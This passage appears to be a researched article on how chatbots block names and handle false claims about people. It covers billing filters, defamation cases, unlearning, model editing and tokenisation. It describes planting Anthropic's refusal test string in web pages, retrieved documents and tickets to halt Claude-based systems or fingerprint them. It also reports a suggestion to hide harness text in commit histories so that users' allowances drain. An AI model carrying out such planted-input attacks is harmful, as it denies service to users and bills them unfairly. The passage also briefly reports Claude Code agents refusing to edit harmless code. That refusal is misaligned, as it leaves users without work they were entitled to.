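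Thariq, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, later gave an explanation that fits these results. A reply to his Hacker News account, trq_, quotes him as blaming "3rd party harness detection" and the way Claude Code copies git information into the system prompt. A harness is the program around a model that sends it requests and carries out its actions. Anthropic did not want subscribers to use their flat-rate allowance with other companies' harnesses, which can run all day. Other commenters thought the check was aimed at one of these, called Hermes. The check apparently treated "HERMES.md" in the system prompt as a sign of that program, although Claude Code had put the text there.

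This is the namesake problem again, with a program in place of a person. Arthur points out that a substring match doesn't show where the text came from, so the file name in an old commit looks the same as the file name in another harness's instructions. He also objects that the software acted silently. The customer saw a message about a used-up balance, which was true but didn't mention that a commit message had caused the request to draw on that balance.

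Anthropic's first response made matters worse. According to a copy of the Hacker News discussion on frontpage, its support team replied that the company was "unable to issue compensation for degraded service or technical errors" that led to wrong billing. Many readers thought a chatbot had written the reply, but one who works in customer support thought a human had pasted it together from stock phrases. According to another commenter, the Anthropic employee Boris Cherny announced that the bug was fixed but did not address the refund. After the story spread, trq_ promised everyone affected a full refund, plus usage credits worth a month's subscription, and said the support process had not been set up to pass such a bug to engineers.

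Similar reports about OpenClaw, a popular harness from outside Anthropic, have weaker evidence. On Hacker News, one user put a fragment of OpenClaw's data format in a commit message, typed "hi", and reported that the connection dropped and the session's usage jumped to 100%. A second user got the error about extra usage but saw no jump. Others could not reproduce either problem, and one had managed an OpenClaw installation with Claude Code for weeks without trouble.

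The failed attempts are weaker evidence than they seem, because one user at first thought that nothing had happened, then found that the single prompt had cost $0.20 of extra usage. Anyone with credit who didn't check the balance could have missed the same charge. Some OpenClaw text therefore probably triggered extra billing on some accounts, but the exact string and the number of accounts are unknown. Nobody published a table of variants like the one for HERMES.md. Arthur sees the same pattern in a third fault, in which Claude Code attached a malware warning to every file it read and some of its agents then refused to edit harmless code. But the warning appeared whatever the file contained, so it did not depend on a matching string.

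Soon afterwards, in May, Anthropic changed its billing rules to allow outside harnesses on paid plans again, but with a separate monthly credit, as Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported. According to The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use*, the credit was to start on 15 June, at $20 to $200 a month for individual subscribers. It also covers the command both sets of testers used to send their one-line prompts. Under the new rules, such a prompt draws on the credit whatever the commit message contains, so repeating the original test no longer shows whether the string match is still there.

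### A string made to stop Claude

Anthropic had earlier published a test string that was meant to stop its models reliably when sent as a prompt. Developers need to test that their software copes when a classifier interrupts an answer and the stop reason "refusal" arrives with no message for the user. Without the string, they would have to write a prompt that really broke Anthropic's rules and hope that the classifier reacted the same way each time. A commenter on Hacker News compared it to GTUBE, a standard line of text that email administrators use to check that a spam filter works.

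The string is a label in capital letters followed by 64 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and A to F). Nobody will type it by accident, and nobody has it as a name, so it almost completely avoids the namesake problem. However, people can still copy it into places Anthropic did not intend.

Aphyr, a blogger annoyed by spam from language models, added the string to every page of his site. When he then asked Claude what was on one of the pages, the chat paused with a notice that Claude Sonnet 4.5's safety filters had flagged it. He found that Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of fetching it again, so a newly added string took time to have an effect. The string also worked only inside the HTML tag for computer code, not in an ordinary paragraph. Aphyr doesn't explain why, but the software that prepares web pages for Claude may copy code exactly and shorten or rewrite other text.

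Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, lists other ways besides web pages that the string could reach Claude: documents that a company's chatbot retrieves to answer questions, error logs, support tickets and messages in shared chats. He classes the result as a denial of service, an attack that makes a system unusable without breaking into it. For instance, a customer could put the string into his own messages to stop a Claude-based program from checking them for violations. An attacker could also use it to find out whether an unnamed chatbot ran on Claude, since the string had no special effect on other companies' models.

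The effect lasted because the app resends the earlier messages, including the string, with each new one. The string therefore still matches after the user changes the subject, and trying again doesn't help. Rewording a question may bring a classifier's score below the threshold, but a string match gives the same result as long as the string is there. Frichette advises developers to have their software clear the affected history automatically and remove the string from any outside text before Claude receives it.

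ChatGPT had the same weakness, because a listed name in a web page or an image could interrupt a chat unrelated to the person. A commenter on Hacker News suggested that projects opposed to AI could hide OpenClaw's text in their commit history to use up the usage allowance of anyone who opened the project in Claude Code. No confirmed case of this is known.

The test string seems to have lost its effect in spring 2026. A Hacker News user tried it with Claude Opus 4.7 and found that the model carried on and could repeat the string. Frichette reports that Anthropic had patched the behaviour as of May, and he keeps his page only as a historical record. Aphyr's pages should therefore no longer stop Claude, unless he has added something else that does.

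### Strings or classifiers

Despite this record, companies still use string matching, even though they have trained classifiers that take context into account. One reason is that searching an answer for thousands of strings takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used to produce the answer, and adds almost no delay. A classifier is itself a model, and it has to run on every answer, or on several stretches of each one.

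Predictability may matter more. If a company has promised that a name will not appear, a string match blocks every spelling it covers, every time. A classifier that is right 99.9% of the time would let the name through once in every thousand attempts, and users who wanted to see it could keep trying. With string matching, an employee can also add or remove a name in a minute and find out afterwards which entry caused a particular stop. With a classifier, the employee may see only that the score was 0.83 and the threshold 0.8.

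Outsiders can investigate a string match. Sasha-id found the HERMES.md rule without access to Anthropic's systems, because each test had a clear yes-or-no result. If a classifier had been adding up weak signals from the whole request, removing one commit message might have changed the result in one project but not in another, and Sasha-id might not have found the cause.

The argument for classifiers is that only they can distinguish between people who share a name. "David Mayer, who taught theatre history" and "David Mayer, the alias of a militant" contain the same string, but the surrounding words show who is meant. Sometimes that context is missing, as in a request to write "Happy birthday, David Mayer", and the classifier's result would have to be a guess or come from a fixed rule. People can also manipulate a classifier by changing the context to lower the score.

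A string search can pick out the few answers that contain a listed name, and a classifier can then examine only those. If one answer in 10,000 contains such a name, the classifier, which needs more computation, runs on only 0.01% of answers. Most namesakes would no longer be blocked, but near spellings that the search misses would still get through, and the app would have to hold back each matched answer while the classifier runs. Arthur describes a similar system for billing, in which a small model checks suspicious requests separately, the company charges extra only after confirming a pattern, and customers can inspect a log of the decisions.

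How precise a filter needs to be also depends on what it does after a match. A precision of 4% wastes some of an employee's time if the filter only flags answers for that employee to read, but it is indefensible if the filter ends the user's chat or spends the user's money. Claude Code's check would have done much less harm if it had only refused the request and shown the user which string had matched. Sasha-id could then have reworded one commit message and kept the $200.98.

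## Why companies block a whole name, and what could replace the block

The companies known to have blocked a name seem mostly to have wanted only to stop a false statement about one person. An employee can correct a wrong entry in a customer database, but a language model has no such entry. What it generates about a person depends on billions of numbers that also shape its answers on every other subject, and the false statement may not have appeared anywhere in its training text.

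It is also hard to tell whether a fix has worked, because chatbots usually choose tokens partly at random. Suppose a chatbot makes a false accusation in one of every 200 answers about somebody. An engineer who asks 20 times has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. But if 1,000 users each ask once, there is a more than 99% chance that at least one of them will see the accusation. Blocking the name is crude, but it stops every answer that contains the name, whatever the answer claims.

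### Hood, Turley and Scorza

Brian Hood had helped expose bribery at a company owned by Australia's central bank, but ChatGPT told users that he had taken part in it and gone to prison. His lawyers wrote to OpenAI in March 2023 and gave it 28 days to correct the errors. According to Ars Technica, the dispute ended in April, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. If OpenAI used the same filter that later stopped ChatGPT at his name, it also blocked the true story that Hood was the whistleblower.

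The accusation against Jonathan Turley became public the same spring. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, asked ChatGPT for examples of sexual harassment by professors at American law schools, without naming Turley. One of the examples in the response was Turley, described as a Georgetown University professor who had harassed a student on a class trip to Alaska, and the response cited a Washington Post article. Turley has never taught at Georgetown, the trip did not happen, and the Post had published no such article.

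Guido Scorza's case began with his rights under the GDPR rather than a threat. In March 2023 his employer, Italy's data protection authority (the Garante), temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italians' data. In April it set conditions for ChatGPT's return, including that people must be able to have false information about themselves corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI introduced a way to request erasure and told the Garante that correction was impossible for the time being. That year, Scorza posted about using the GDPR to remove his data. What he asked for and how OpenAI responded are not public, but a filter on names is an obvious tool for a company that has agreed to erase statements it can't correct.

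### A wrong birthday

A 2024 complaint gives the clearest account of why OpenAI would block everything about a person to remove one fact. The Austrian group noyb, which brings privacy cases, filed it on behalf of an unnamed public figure. Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) identified him as Max Schrems, the group's founder. ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth when asked for his.

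The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate. It gives people the right to have their data erased, to have false data corrected, and to obtain a copy of what a company holds about them. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase a complainant's false date of birth because it had no way to correct it. OpenAI could block data in response to certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but only by blocking all information about him.

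According to the complaint, such a block only hides the data at the output stage, while OpenAI goes on processing it. OpenAI's counter-argument, as the complaint reports it, was that removing everything about a public figure would interfere with the public's right to be informed. This is a good argument against a name block, and it applies equally to the blocks OpenAI had on Hood, Turley and others. But it justifies leaving the wrong date in place only if nothing narrower than a name block is possible. It is not hard for a classifier to recognise a sentence that gives a date of birth for Max Schrems, so OpenAI's "can't" may have meant that it had not built such a check.

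noyb's position has a difficulty too. If the model computes the wrong date afresh each time, it is unclear what OpenAI would have to erase. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model doesn't store personal data at all, so people's rights apply to a chatbot's input and output but not to the model itself. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, was less generous to developers that December. It said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that authorities must decide case by case. On Hamburg's view an output filter may be all the law can demand, while on noyb's it leaves the violation in place.

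The privacy researcher Łukasz Olejnik had received the same response in an earlier dispute, which led to a complaint in Poland. He had asked what data OpenAI held about him and how it had obtained the data. At one point, he writes, OpenAI tried to "comply" by blocking the generation of data about him. He called this an obvious misunderstanding, since a block doesn't help someone who wants to see the data.

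noyb's second complaint is about a much worse error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to murder the third, and received a 21-year sentence. noyb (2025) points out that the story also contained true details: his home town, the fact that he has three sons, and something close to the age gap between them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* cautions that it is unclear how the answer came about. OpenAI replied to Holmen's complaint with a standard text.

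This time noyb wants more than a filter, and has asked Norway's authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model (train it further) until its statements about Holmen are accurate. In the complaint, noyb concedes that ChatGPT has since gained web search, which may make a repeat less likely.

### What happened when Meta blocked a name

Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, provides the best-documented case of a name block outside OpenAI. Robby Starbuck, an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, learned in August 2024 that Meta AI was linking him to the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He says he was at home in Tennessee. In Starbuck (2025), in *Robert Starbuck v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the complaint that opened his defamation suit, he alleges the following sequence:

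| Date | Type of question | Reported answer |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Typed, about Starbuck | He was at the riot and faced a criminal charge |
| December 2024, after Meta reported "enhancements" | Typed, about Starbuck | The same claims |
| About 11 April 2025 | Typed, about Starbuck | "Sorry, I can't help you with this request right now." |
| April 2025 | Typed, about who changed diversity policies at IBM, Walmart and Tractor Supply | Starbuck's name, then the riot claim in reply to the next question |
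| About 21 April 2025 | Spoken, about Starbuck | The riot claim, a guilty plea and Holocaust denial |

These are one side's allegations, and no court tested them. But they are specific, and the complaint cites screenshots and a video recording for most of them.

The fourth row suggests how the block worked. ChatGPT's filter had apparently checked answers, but if Starbuck's test went as he describes, Meta AI printed his name twice without stopping. Meta's check probably applied to questions instead, or the model had learned to decline direct questions about him. The voice feature apparently had no such check, or one that failed. Starbuck could see only the answers, so he didn't have enough evidence for his own explanation, that the lies remained in Meta's "training data".

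In a public statement, Starbuck said that Meta had "blacklisted" his name, but that Meta AI still included it in news stories and users could then ask for more about him (Parvini, 2025, *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta*). His complaint also objects to the block itself, arguing that a refusal invites users to wonder what he did to get banned.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, apologised on X for the results and for the fact that "the fix we put in place didn't address the underlying problem". He did not say what the fix was, but Deseret News thought it was the refusal message. The newspaper found that, by the Friday after the suit was filed, Meta AI was again answering simple questions about Starbuck with an ordinary summary of his career.

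Starbuck and Meta settled in August 2025. Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on preventing "bias" in its AI systems, according to Duffy's *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor*. The settlement did not resolve whether Meta was legally responsible for the claims or whether blocking his name had been an adequate response.

### What courts and regulators have decided

By then, American courts had decided one such case on the evidence. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit about gun rights, and the summary included a false claim that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025. The law professor Eric Goldman sets out the court's three reasons in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. Riehl had seen the warnings about errors and within 90 minutes knew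 the claim was false, so a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken it as fact. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless, let alone that it acted with "actual malice", which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring whether it is. He also admitted that he had suffered no damage.

Each reason depends on facts that may differ in the next case. Tedone (2026) observes in *AI one year on* that readers may take answers more seriously as chatbots become more accurate, and a false claim may reach far more people than one sceptical journalist. Warnings also have limits. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Parvini that a company can't call everything it says unreliable and then add that "this guy's a murderer".

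Walters had not asked OpenAI for a retraction, which ruled out punitive damages. Starbuck had warned Meta repeatedly and based his argument for actual malice on those warnings. Such a warning gives a company a strong reason to act quickly, and blocking the name is the quickest response.

Starbuck later sued Google too, over claims that included sexual assault and a shooting. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let that case go forward, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) reports. She distinguished it from Walters, which a court had decided after both sides had gathered evidence, and did not yet decide what effect Google's warnings had. Starbuck relied partly on a statement by Google's AI that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Chatbots are not reliable sources on their own audiences or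 filters, but Delaware's rules at this stage require only that an allegation be conceivable.

The Regional Court of Munich went further and issued a temporary injunction against Google over AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, which had tied two publishers to scams. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026) quotes a report that the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements. Google argued that users could check the linked pages, but the court replied that people aren't normally excused for a statement just because others can disprove it.

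No European authority has yet ruled on either of noyb's complaints. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, its log of the birthday case, records that the Austrian authority first tried to broker a settlement, then decided that the case was not Austria's alone to handle. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises OpenAI because its European base is in Dublin, passed the birthday case to a complaints unit in January 2025. The Holmen case also went to Ireland, and noyb still lists it as pending more than a year and a half after filing.

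Italy's €15 million fine against OpenAI would not have settled the matter either, because the violations listed by the Court of Rome (2026) concern an unreported data breach, the legal basis for training, the privacy policy, age checks and a public information campaign, but not accuracy. The court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. It considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*. That ground was jurisdiction, because Ireland had become the lead authority, according to Gupta (2024) in *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026*.

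The closest thing to European guidance on accuracy is a 2024 report in which the European Data Protection Board's ChatGPT task force said that warning users about errors is useful but not enough to satisfy the GDPR's accuracy principle. A warning that helped OpenAI win in Georgia may therefore count for much less in Ireland.

### Checking claims instead of names

A narrower filter would search for the name, then use a classifier to judge whether the text states or implies a listed false claim about that person. For Schrems, it would block a sentence that gives his date of birth but allow the rest of his biography. For Holmen, it would block any accusation of a crime.

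Such a filter covers only claims that somebody has reported. Meta AI's alleged errors about Starbuck began with the riot and included Holocaust denial within nine months, so a list from August 2024 would have missed the later ones. A list that covers every kind of crime and disgrace would block true reports about people who have been convicted, unless each entry applies to one person.

The more ambitious version checks every claim without a list. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for this and tested it on biographies. The method uses a language model to split the text into single-fact statements, then compares each one with Wikipedia. Human checkers found that Wikipedia supported only 58% of the statements in ChatGPT's biographies, and the automatic version came within two percentage points of that score. But the score is an average, so a true statement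 marked false can cancel out a false one marked true, whereas a filter has to judge each statement correctly.

The results are less impressive on single statements. In *Long-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Yang, Song and colleagues (2024) had a model check each statement with Google searches. It agreed with human raters on 72% of about 16,000 statements. The researchers then re-examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with the model in 76. The model was therefore wrong on roughly 7% of all statements (24% of the 28%), plus any on which it and the raters made the same mistake. In 2025, OpenAI used a similar checker to measure GPT-5's accuracy and reported 75% agreement with humans.

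An error rate of 7% is tolerable for a benchmark, but in a biography with 30 statements the checker would get about two wrong. The method also works worst for the people who most need it. No web page says that Arve Hjalmar Holmen did not kill his sons, so a checker can find only that no source supports the claim that he did. A company could remove every unsupported accusation of a crime. This would have protected Holmen, but it would also remove some true accusations for which the search failed to find evidence.

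### Answering from sources

Retrieval is meant to prevent a false claim rather than catch it afterwards. The software searches the web or a database, gives the model the most relevant passages, and instructs it to answer from them. These passages supply part of the record the model lacks. If a page is wrong, its publisher can correct it, and the next answer may change without any change to the model.

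Searching for sources seems to have worked for Starbuck on other chatbots. His complaint quotes answers in which ChatGPT and Grok searched court records and news reports, found nothing that placed him at the riot, and named Meta AI as the origin of the claim. He chose these examples to make Meta look careless, but they also show that the information needed to answer correctly was available.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025) is the largest test of such answers. Journalists in 18 countries rated about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was seriously flawed in 31%, for example because the linked page did not support the claim, and 20% had major errors of accuracy. The answers date from mid-2025, and newer models probably do better.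 In OpenAI's own tests that year, with web search on, 4.8% of answers from GPT-5's reasoning model had a major factual error, compared with 22% from its predecessor, o3.

A search for a name may return pages about somebody else. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft in 2023 after Bing's AI summary combined his biography with that of Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had gone to prison for plotting to fight against American forces. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), which counts nine such suits in the United States, uses this case as its example of a chatbot merging documents about similarly named people. The search had treated the two spellings as equivalent, which is usually helpful but here produced a false accusation. The Munich court found a similar mixture in a summary that connected the two publishers with dubious companies, although none of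 the linked pages did so.

A model can produce a false claim even from a correct source. In April 2023, Bing repeated the harassment story about Turley and cited the newspaper column in which he had denied it.

### Unlearning

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if certain material had not been in its training text. The certain way to do this is to remove the material and train the model again from the start, which is far too expensive to do for each complaint. Cheaper methods continue the training with two goals. If *L* measures how badly the model predicts a text, they adjust the model's weights *θ* to minimise

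*L*(keep, *θ*) − *λ* · *L*(forget, *θ*)

The first term preserves the model's performance on ordinary text, the second makes the model worse at the text it should forget, and the number *λ* sets the balance between them. If *λ* is too low, the model still knows the facts it should forget, but if it is too high, the model also loses facts about related people and may stop writing sensibly.

In *RWKU*, Jin, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could be made to forget 200 famous people without losing related knowledge. Models that no longer answered direct questions about a person often still revealed the facts when the question took another form, such as a sentence with a blank to fill in. Methods that removed the facts more thoroughly also tended to damage what the model could say about people and things connected with that person.

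Unlearning often leaves the knowledge in the model. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) took models that had undergone unlearning and rounded their weights to 4 bits each, a common way to reduce the memory a model needs. Models whose training had also protected their general ability retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose before the rounding, and 83% after it. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that many of them rounded to the same values as the original weights. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) found that retraining models on some of the forgotten facts recovered 88% of the original accuracy on others.

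These failures matter less for ChatGPT than for a model anyone can download, because users of a closed chatbot can't retrain it or round its weights. But the company routinely does both, and could undo an earlier fix without noticing.

A larger problem is that the false claim that Holmen committed murder was presumably not in the training text, so there was no passage for OpenAI to make the model forget. Unlearning everything about Holmen would amount to blocking his name inside the model. That might be worse than a filter, which stops the answer, because a model that has lost the true facts about someone may invent false ones.

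### Editing a fact

Model editing is closer to what Schrems wanted, because it replaces one fact with another. The best-known method, ROME, comes from Meng, Bau, Andonian and Belinkov (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They found that certain middle layers do much of the work of recalling facts. In such a layer, a list of numbers *k* that represents the subject, say Max Schrems, goes through a table of weights *W* and comes out as another list, *v*, which carries information about him to later layers. The editor first computes a list *v*\* that leads the model to give the correct date. It then changes the table to

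*W*′ = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives exactly *v*\*. The matrix *C* summarises the lists that the layer usually receives for other subjects. It directs the change away from those lists, so that facts about the other subjects shift as little as possible.

In early tests, editing appeared to succeed in nearly every case. Yang, Sun, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that much of this success came from the testing method. At each step, the earlier tests gave the model the correct answer so far and checked only whether it predicted the next token. When the edited models had to write the whole answer themselves, average success fell from about 96% to 38.5%. Editing also failed badly when the researchers made 1,000 edits to one model in succession, and a company with hundreds of millions of users could receive that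 many complaints.

*Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested several editing methods on more than 6,000 false answers that models had given. Some methods worked well on the original questions. But when a question required the model to reason from the corrected fact, editing barely helped and sometimes made the answers worse. For example, a model could give Schrems's corrected date of birth and still get his age wrong.

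*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* by Cohen, Biran, Yoran and colleagues (2024) also examined damage to related facts. If an edit changes who somebody's mother is, for example, the answer about his siblings may have to change too. Across about 5,000 edits, the methods that altered the model's weights often failed to make such changes consistently. A simple alternative, which left the model unchanged and stated the new fact in the prompt, got the best results.

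A company could use its existing list of names to add corrections instead of ending chats. When the software finds "Arve Hjalmar Holmen" in a question, it would add a note to the system prompt saying that he has no criminal record. The note would take up a few dozen tokens, and an employee could correct it like a database entry. This method would not work for indirect questions, such as the one about IBM and Walmart, unless the software also checked the answer and had the model rewrite it. For a common name, the note would have to specify which person it was about. Huang and colleagues also found that a model can abandon a correction in the prompt when a user insists that the answer is wrong.

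The note might also spread the accusation it is meant to stop. When Meta AI began answering questions about Starbuck again in May 2025, it told users, in replies quoted by Deseret News, that it had falsely accused him of involvement in the riot and of denying the Holocaust. Someone who had asked only who Starbuck was would have learned of the accusations from these corrections.

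## How a tokeniser splits a name

Any correction a company adds to a prompt still passes through the tokeniser, which may split two similar names quite differently. The tokeniser is therefore an obvious possible cause when a chatbot fails on a single spelling.

### Building a vocabulary by merging

Developers build the vocabulary before they train the model, usually by running byte-pair encoding on a sample of text. Suppose the sample contains only three words: "may" 100 times, "mayor" 40 times and "mayer" 10 times. The program breaks every word into letters and counts neighbouring pairs. The pair "m" and "a" occurs 150 times, and so does the pair "a" and "y". In a tie the program takes the pair it found first, so it first merges "m" and "a" into a new piece, "ma". It then counts the pairs again and makes the next merge.

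| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | "mayor" becomes | "mayer" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | m + a (tied with a + y) | 150 | ma, y, o, r | ma, y, e, r |
| 2 | ma + y | 150 | may, o, r | may, e, r |
| 3 | may + o (tied with o + r) | 40 | mayo, r | may, e, r |
| 4 | mayo + r | 40 | mayor | may, e, r |

If the developers stop here, "mayor" is one token and "mayer" is three. The tokeniser applies the same merges, in the same order, to any text it receives later. None of them fits "meyer", which wasn't in the sample, so the model receives that name as five single-letter tokens. Only the tokens "e" and "r" occur in both "mayer" and "meyer".

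Two more merges would have made "mayer" a single token as well. Whether a name stays whole therefore depends on how often it occurs in the sample and how many merges the developers allow. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with vocabularies of 32,000 to 262,000 tokens. Those tokens must also cover ordinary words, fragments of computer code and text in other languages. Frequent names become single tokens early, while a rare name, or a foreign one that the sample seldom contains, stays split into pieces that are frequent in other words. The model receives the same token for the "may" in "mayer" as for the verb "may".

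The third merge also added "mayo" to the vocabulary, where it remains even though no word in the sample uses it after the fourth merge. Leftovers like this are one source of under-trained tokens.

### Which names stay whole

A tokeniser can keep "Emily" as one token but split "Emilee" into "Emi" and "lee". *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) tested 497,583 first names, mostly from Florida's voter roll, on the tokenisers of 12 models. It counted a name as whole if it was a single token in any of eight forms, which differed in capitals and in whether a space came first. Only 23,095 names (4.6%) were whole in at least one tokeniser, and 4,052 were whole in all 12. GPT-5's tokeniser kept 13,575 whole, compared with 8,685 for GPT-4's. The figures fall to 6,769 for GPT-5 and 5,051 for GPT-4 when counting only the form names usually take inside a sentence, with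 a capital letter and a space before it.

These shares are low partly because the list includes many rare names. Among 7,469 common names, 64.8% of those typical of white men stayed whole in at least one tokeniser, compared with only 12.1% of those typical of Black women. Shorter names and names with more bearers were more likely to stay whole. But after Nayeem and Rafiei adjusted for both factors, the odds that a typically Black name stayed whole were still only 0.42 times those for a typically white name.

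Byte-pair encoding builds its vocabulary from how often strings appear in text, so a name that is common among Florida's voters can still be rare in the books and web pages developers used. This probably explains much of the remaining gap, but developers seldom publish their samples, so outsiders can't check.

Names in non-Latin scripts have a further disadvantage because most current tokenisers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, rather than letters. In the usual encoding, "Maria" takes 5 bytes, the Russian "Мария" takes 10 and the Georgian "მარია" takes 15. To become single tokens, they need 4, 9 and 14 joins respectively, and every intermediate piece has to be frequent enough to enter the tokeniser's vocabulary. In 2023 Willison found that an early GPT tokeniser needed two tokens for the single Japanese character 名, which means "name". It also split a five-word Spanish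 sentence into eight tokens, cutting " manzanas" (apples) into " man", "zan" and "as".

Newer vocabularies are larger and probably split Spanish words into fewer tokens. Nayeem and Rafiei used only American records, so their figures can't show how many tokens a typical Georgian or Japanese name takes today.

### Spaces, capitals, accents and hyphens

A tokeniser first uses a fixed pattern to cut text into chunks, and merging happens only inside each chunk, according to Docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.5.1*, the documentation for a copy of OpenAI's tokeniser software. The GPT-4 pattern, reproduced by the software directory Glama, keeps a run of letters together with at most one character in front of it, such as a space, a bracket or a hyphen. "David Mayer" therefore becomes the chunks "David" and " Mayer", and no single token can contain both names.

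The character before a name often changes how the tokeniser splits it. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists how GPT-4's tokeniser treats "strawberry" in different surroundings. Capitalisation can also change the split. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from one of Mistral's models, and *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) gives several from Meta's Llama 3.

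| Text | Tokeniser | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| strawberry | GPT-4 | str, aw, berry |
| Strawberry | GPT-4 | Str, aw, berry |
| -strawberry | GPT-4 | -str, aw, berry |
| Hollywood | Mistral | Hollywood |
| hollywood | Mistral | hol, ly, wood |
| Running | Llama 3 | Running |
| RUNNING | Llama 3 | RUN, NING |
| RuNnInG | Llama 3 | Ru, N, n, In, G |

When "strawberry" has a space in front, it uses none of the three tokens in the first row. Vocabularies often store a word both with and without the space, and each version has its own number and embedding. Rabe and colleagues found 11 versions of "apple" in GPT-4's vocabulary, counting capitals and other variants. The model has to learn from its training text that all these tokens stand for the same word. *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (2026) cites earlier work in which capitalised and uncapitalised versions of a word had unrelated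 representations.

Users can't see most of this. *Say Anything but This* (2026) describes models that replace a word's token that includes a leading space with the one that doesn't, or the reverse, while the text on screen looks the same. The space can still affect results. *Lost in Space* (2025) found that answer formats beginning with a space did better than otherwise identical ones without it.

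An accent adds bytes, so the five letters of "Renée" take six or seven bytes, depending on which of the two Unicode forms of é the text uses. The two forms can produce different tokens unless the tokeniser normalises the text first, as some do. Grammar can also add an accent, as when the German word "hoch" (high) becomes "höher" or "höchste". Rabe and colleagues counted 19 different tokens across the forms of that word.

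GPT-4's pattern groups a hyphen with the letters after it, so "Hart-Lowell" becomes "Hart" and "-Lowell", and the second chunk may split differently from " Lowell". An apostrophe can be more disruptive, because the pattern first checks for English endings such as 's and 't. "O'Brien" becomes "O" and "'Brien", but "O'Sullivan" becomes "O", "'S" and "ullivan". These endings match only with a straight apostrophe, so a curly one, which many word processors insert, leaves "’Sullivan" in one chunk.

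### Spelling, counting and copying

A model receives "berry" as a number, not five letters, so it has to learn from other text that the word contains two r's. Rabe and colleagues measured the effect by training two versions of a small model on the same text and adding spelling information to the embeddings of one. The version with spelling information was 27.4% accurate at counting a given letter in a word, compared with 12.6% for the ordinary version, and 16.2% accurate at naming the letter in a given position, compared with 10.3%. Neither version could spell a word backwards.

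In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried a different remedy on Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model, without retraining it. They split the words in the prompt into single letters, each its own token. On 1,001 counting questions, the model's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5%. The ordinary split therefore accounted for some of the mistakes, but the model still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong.

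A mistake that spread widely online in September 2026 shows the same limit. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video in which ChatGPT's voice mode spells out "s-e-v-e-n-t-e-e-n" correctly but insists that the word has three e's. The letters were available to the model, so its mistake was in counting them. An OpenAI employee said that the voice mode was running an older model, not GPT-6.

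To copy a name, the model must produce all its tokens in the right order. If *pᵢ* is the probability of getting token *i* right after the tokens before it, the chance of copying a name of *n* tokens correctly is

P(name) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*

If a model gets each token right 99% of the time, it gets a one-token name wrong about once in 100 attempts and a five-token name wrong about five times. Real models probably do better on long names, because the first tokens make the later ones easier to predict.

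When Zheng and colleagues split ordinary words in unusual places, Llama 3.1 8B copied 92% of them correctly. But when given a misspelt word and a correctly spelt word split unusually, it identified the misspelling only 55.8% of the time, hardly better than guessing. A model that treats an unfamiliar split as a typing error might "correct" Emilee to Emily. The test is only indirect evidence of this, because the prompt asked the model to fix typos and the words were not rare names.

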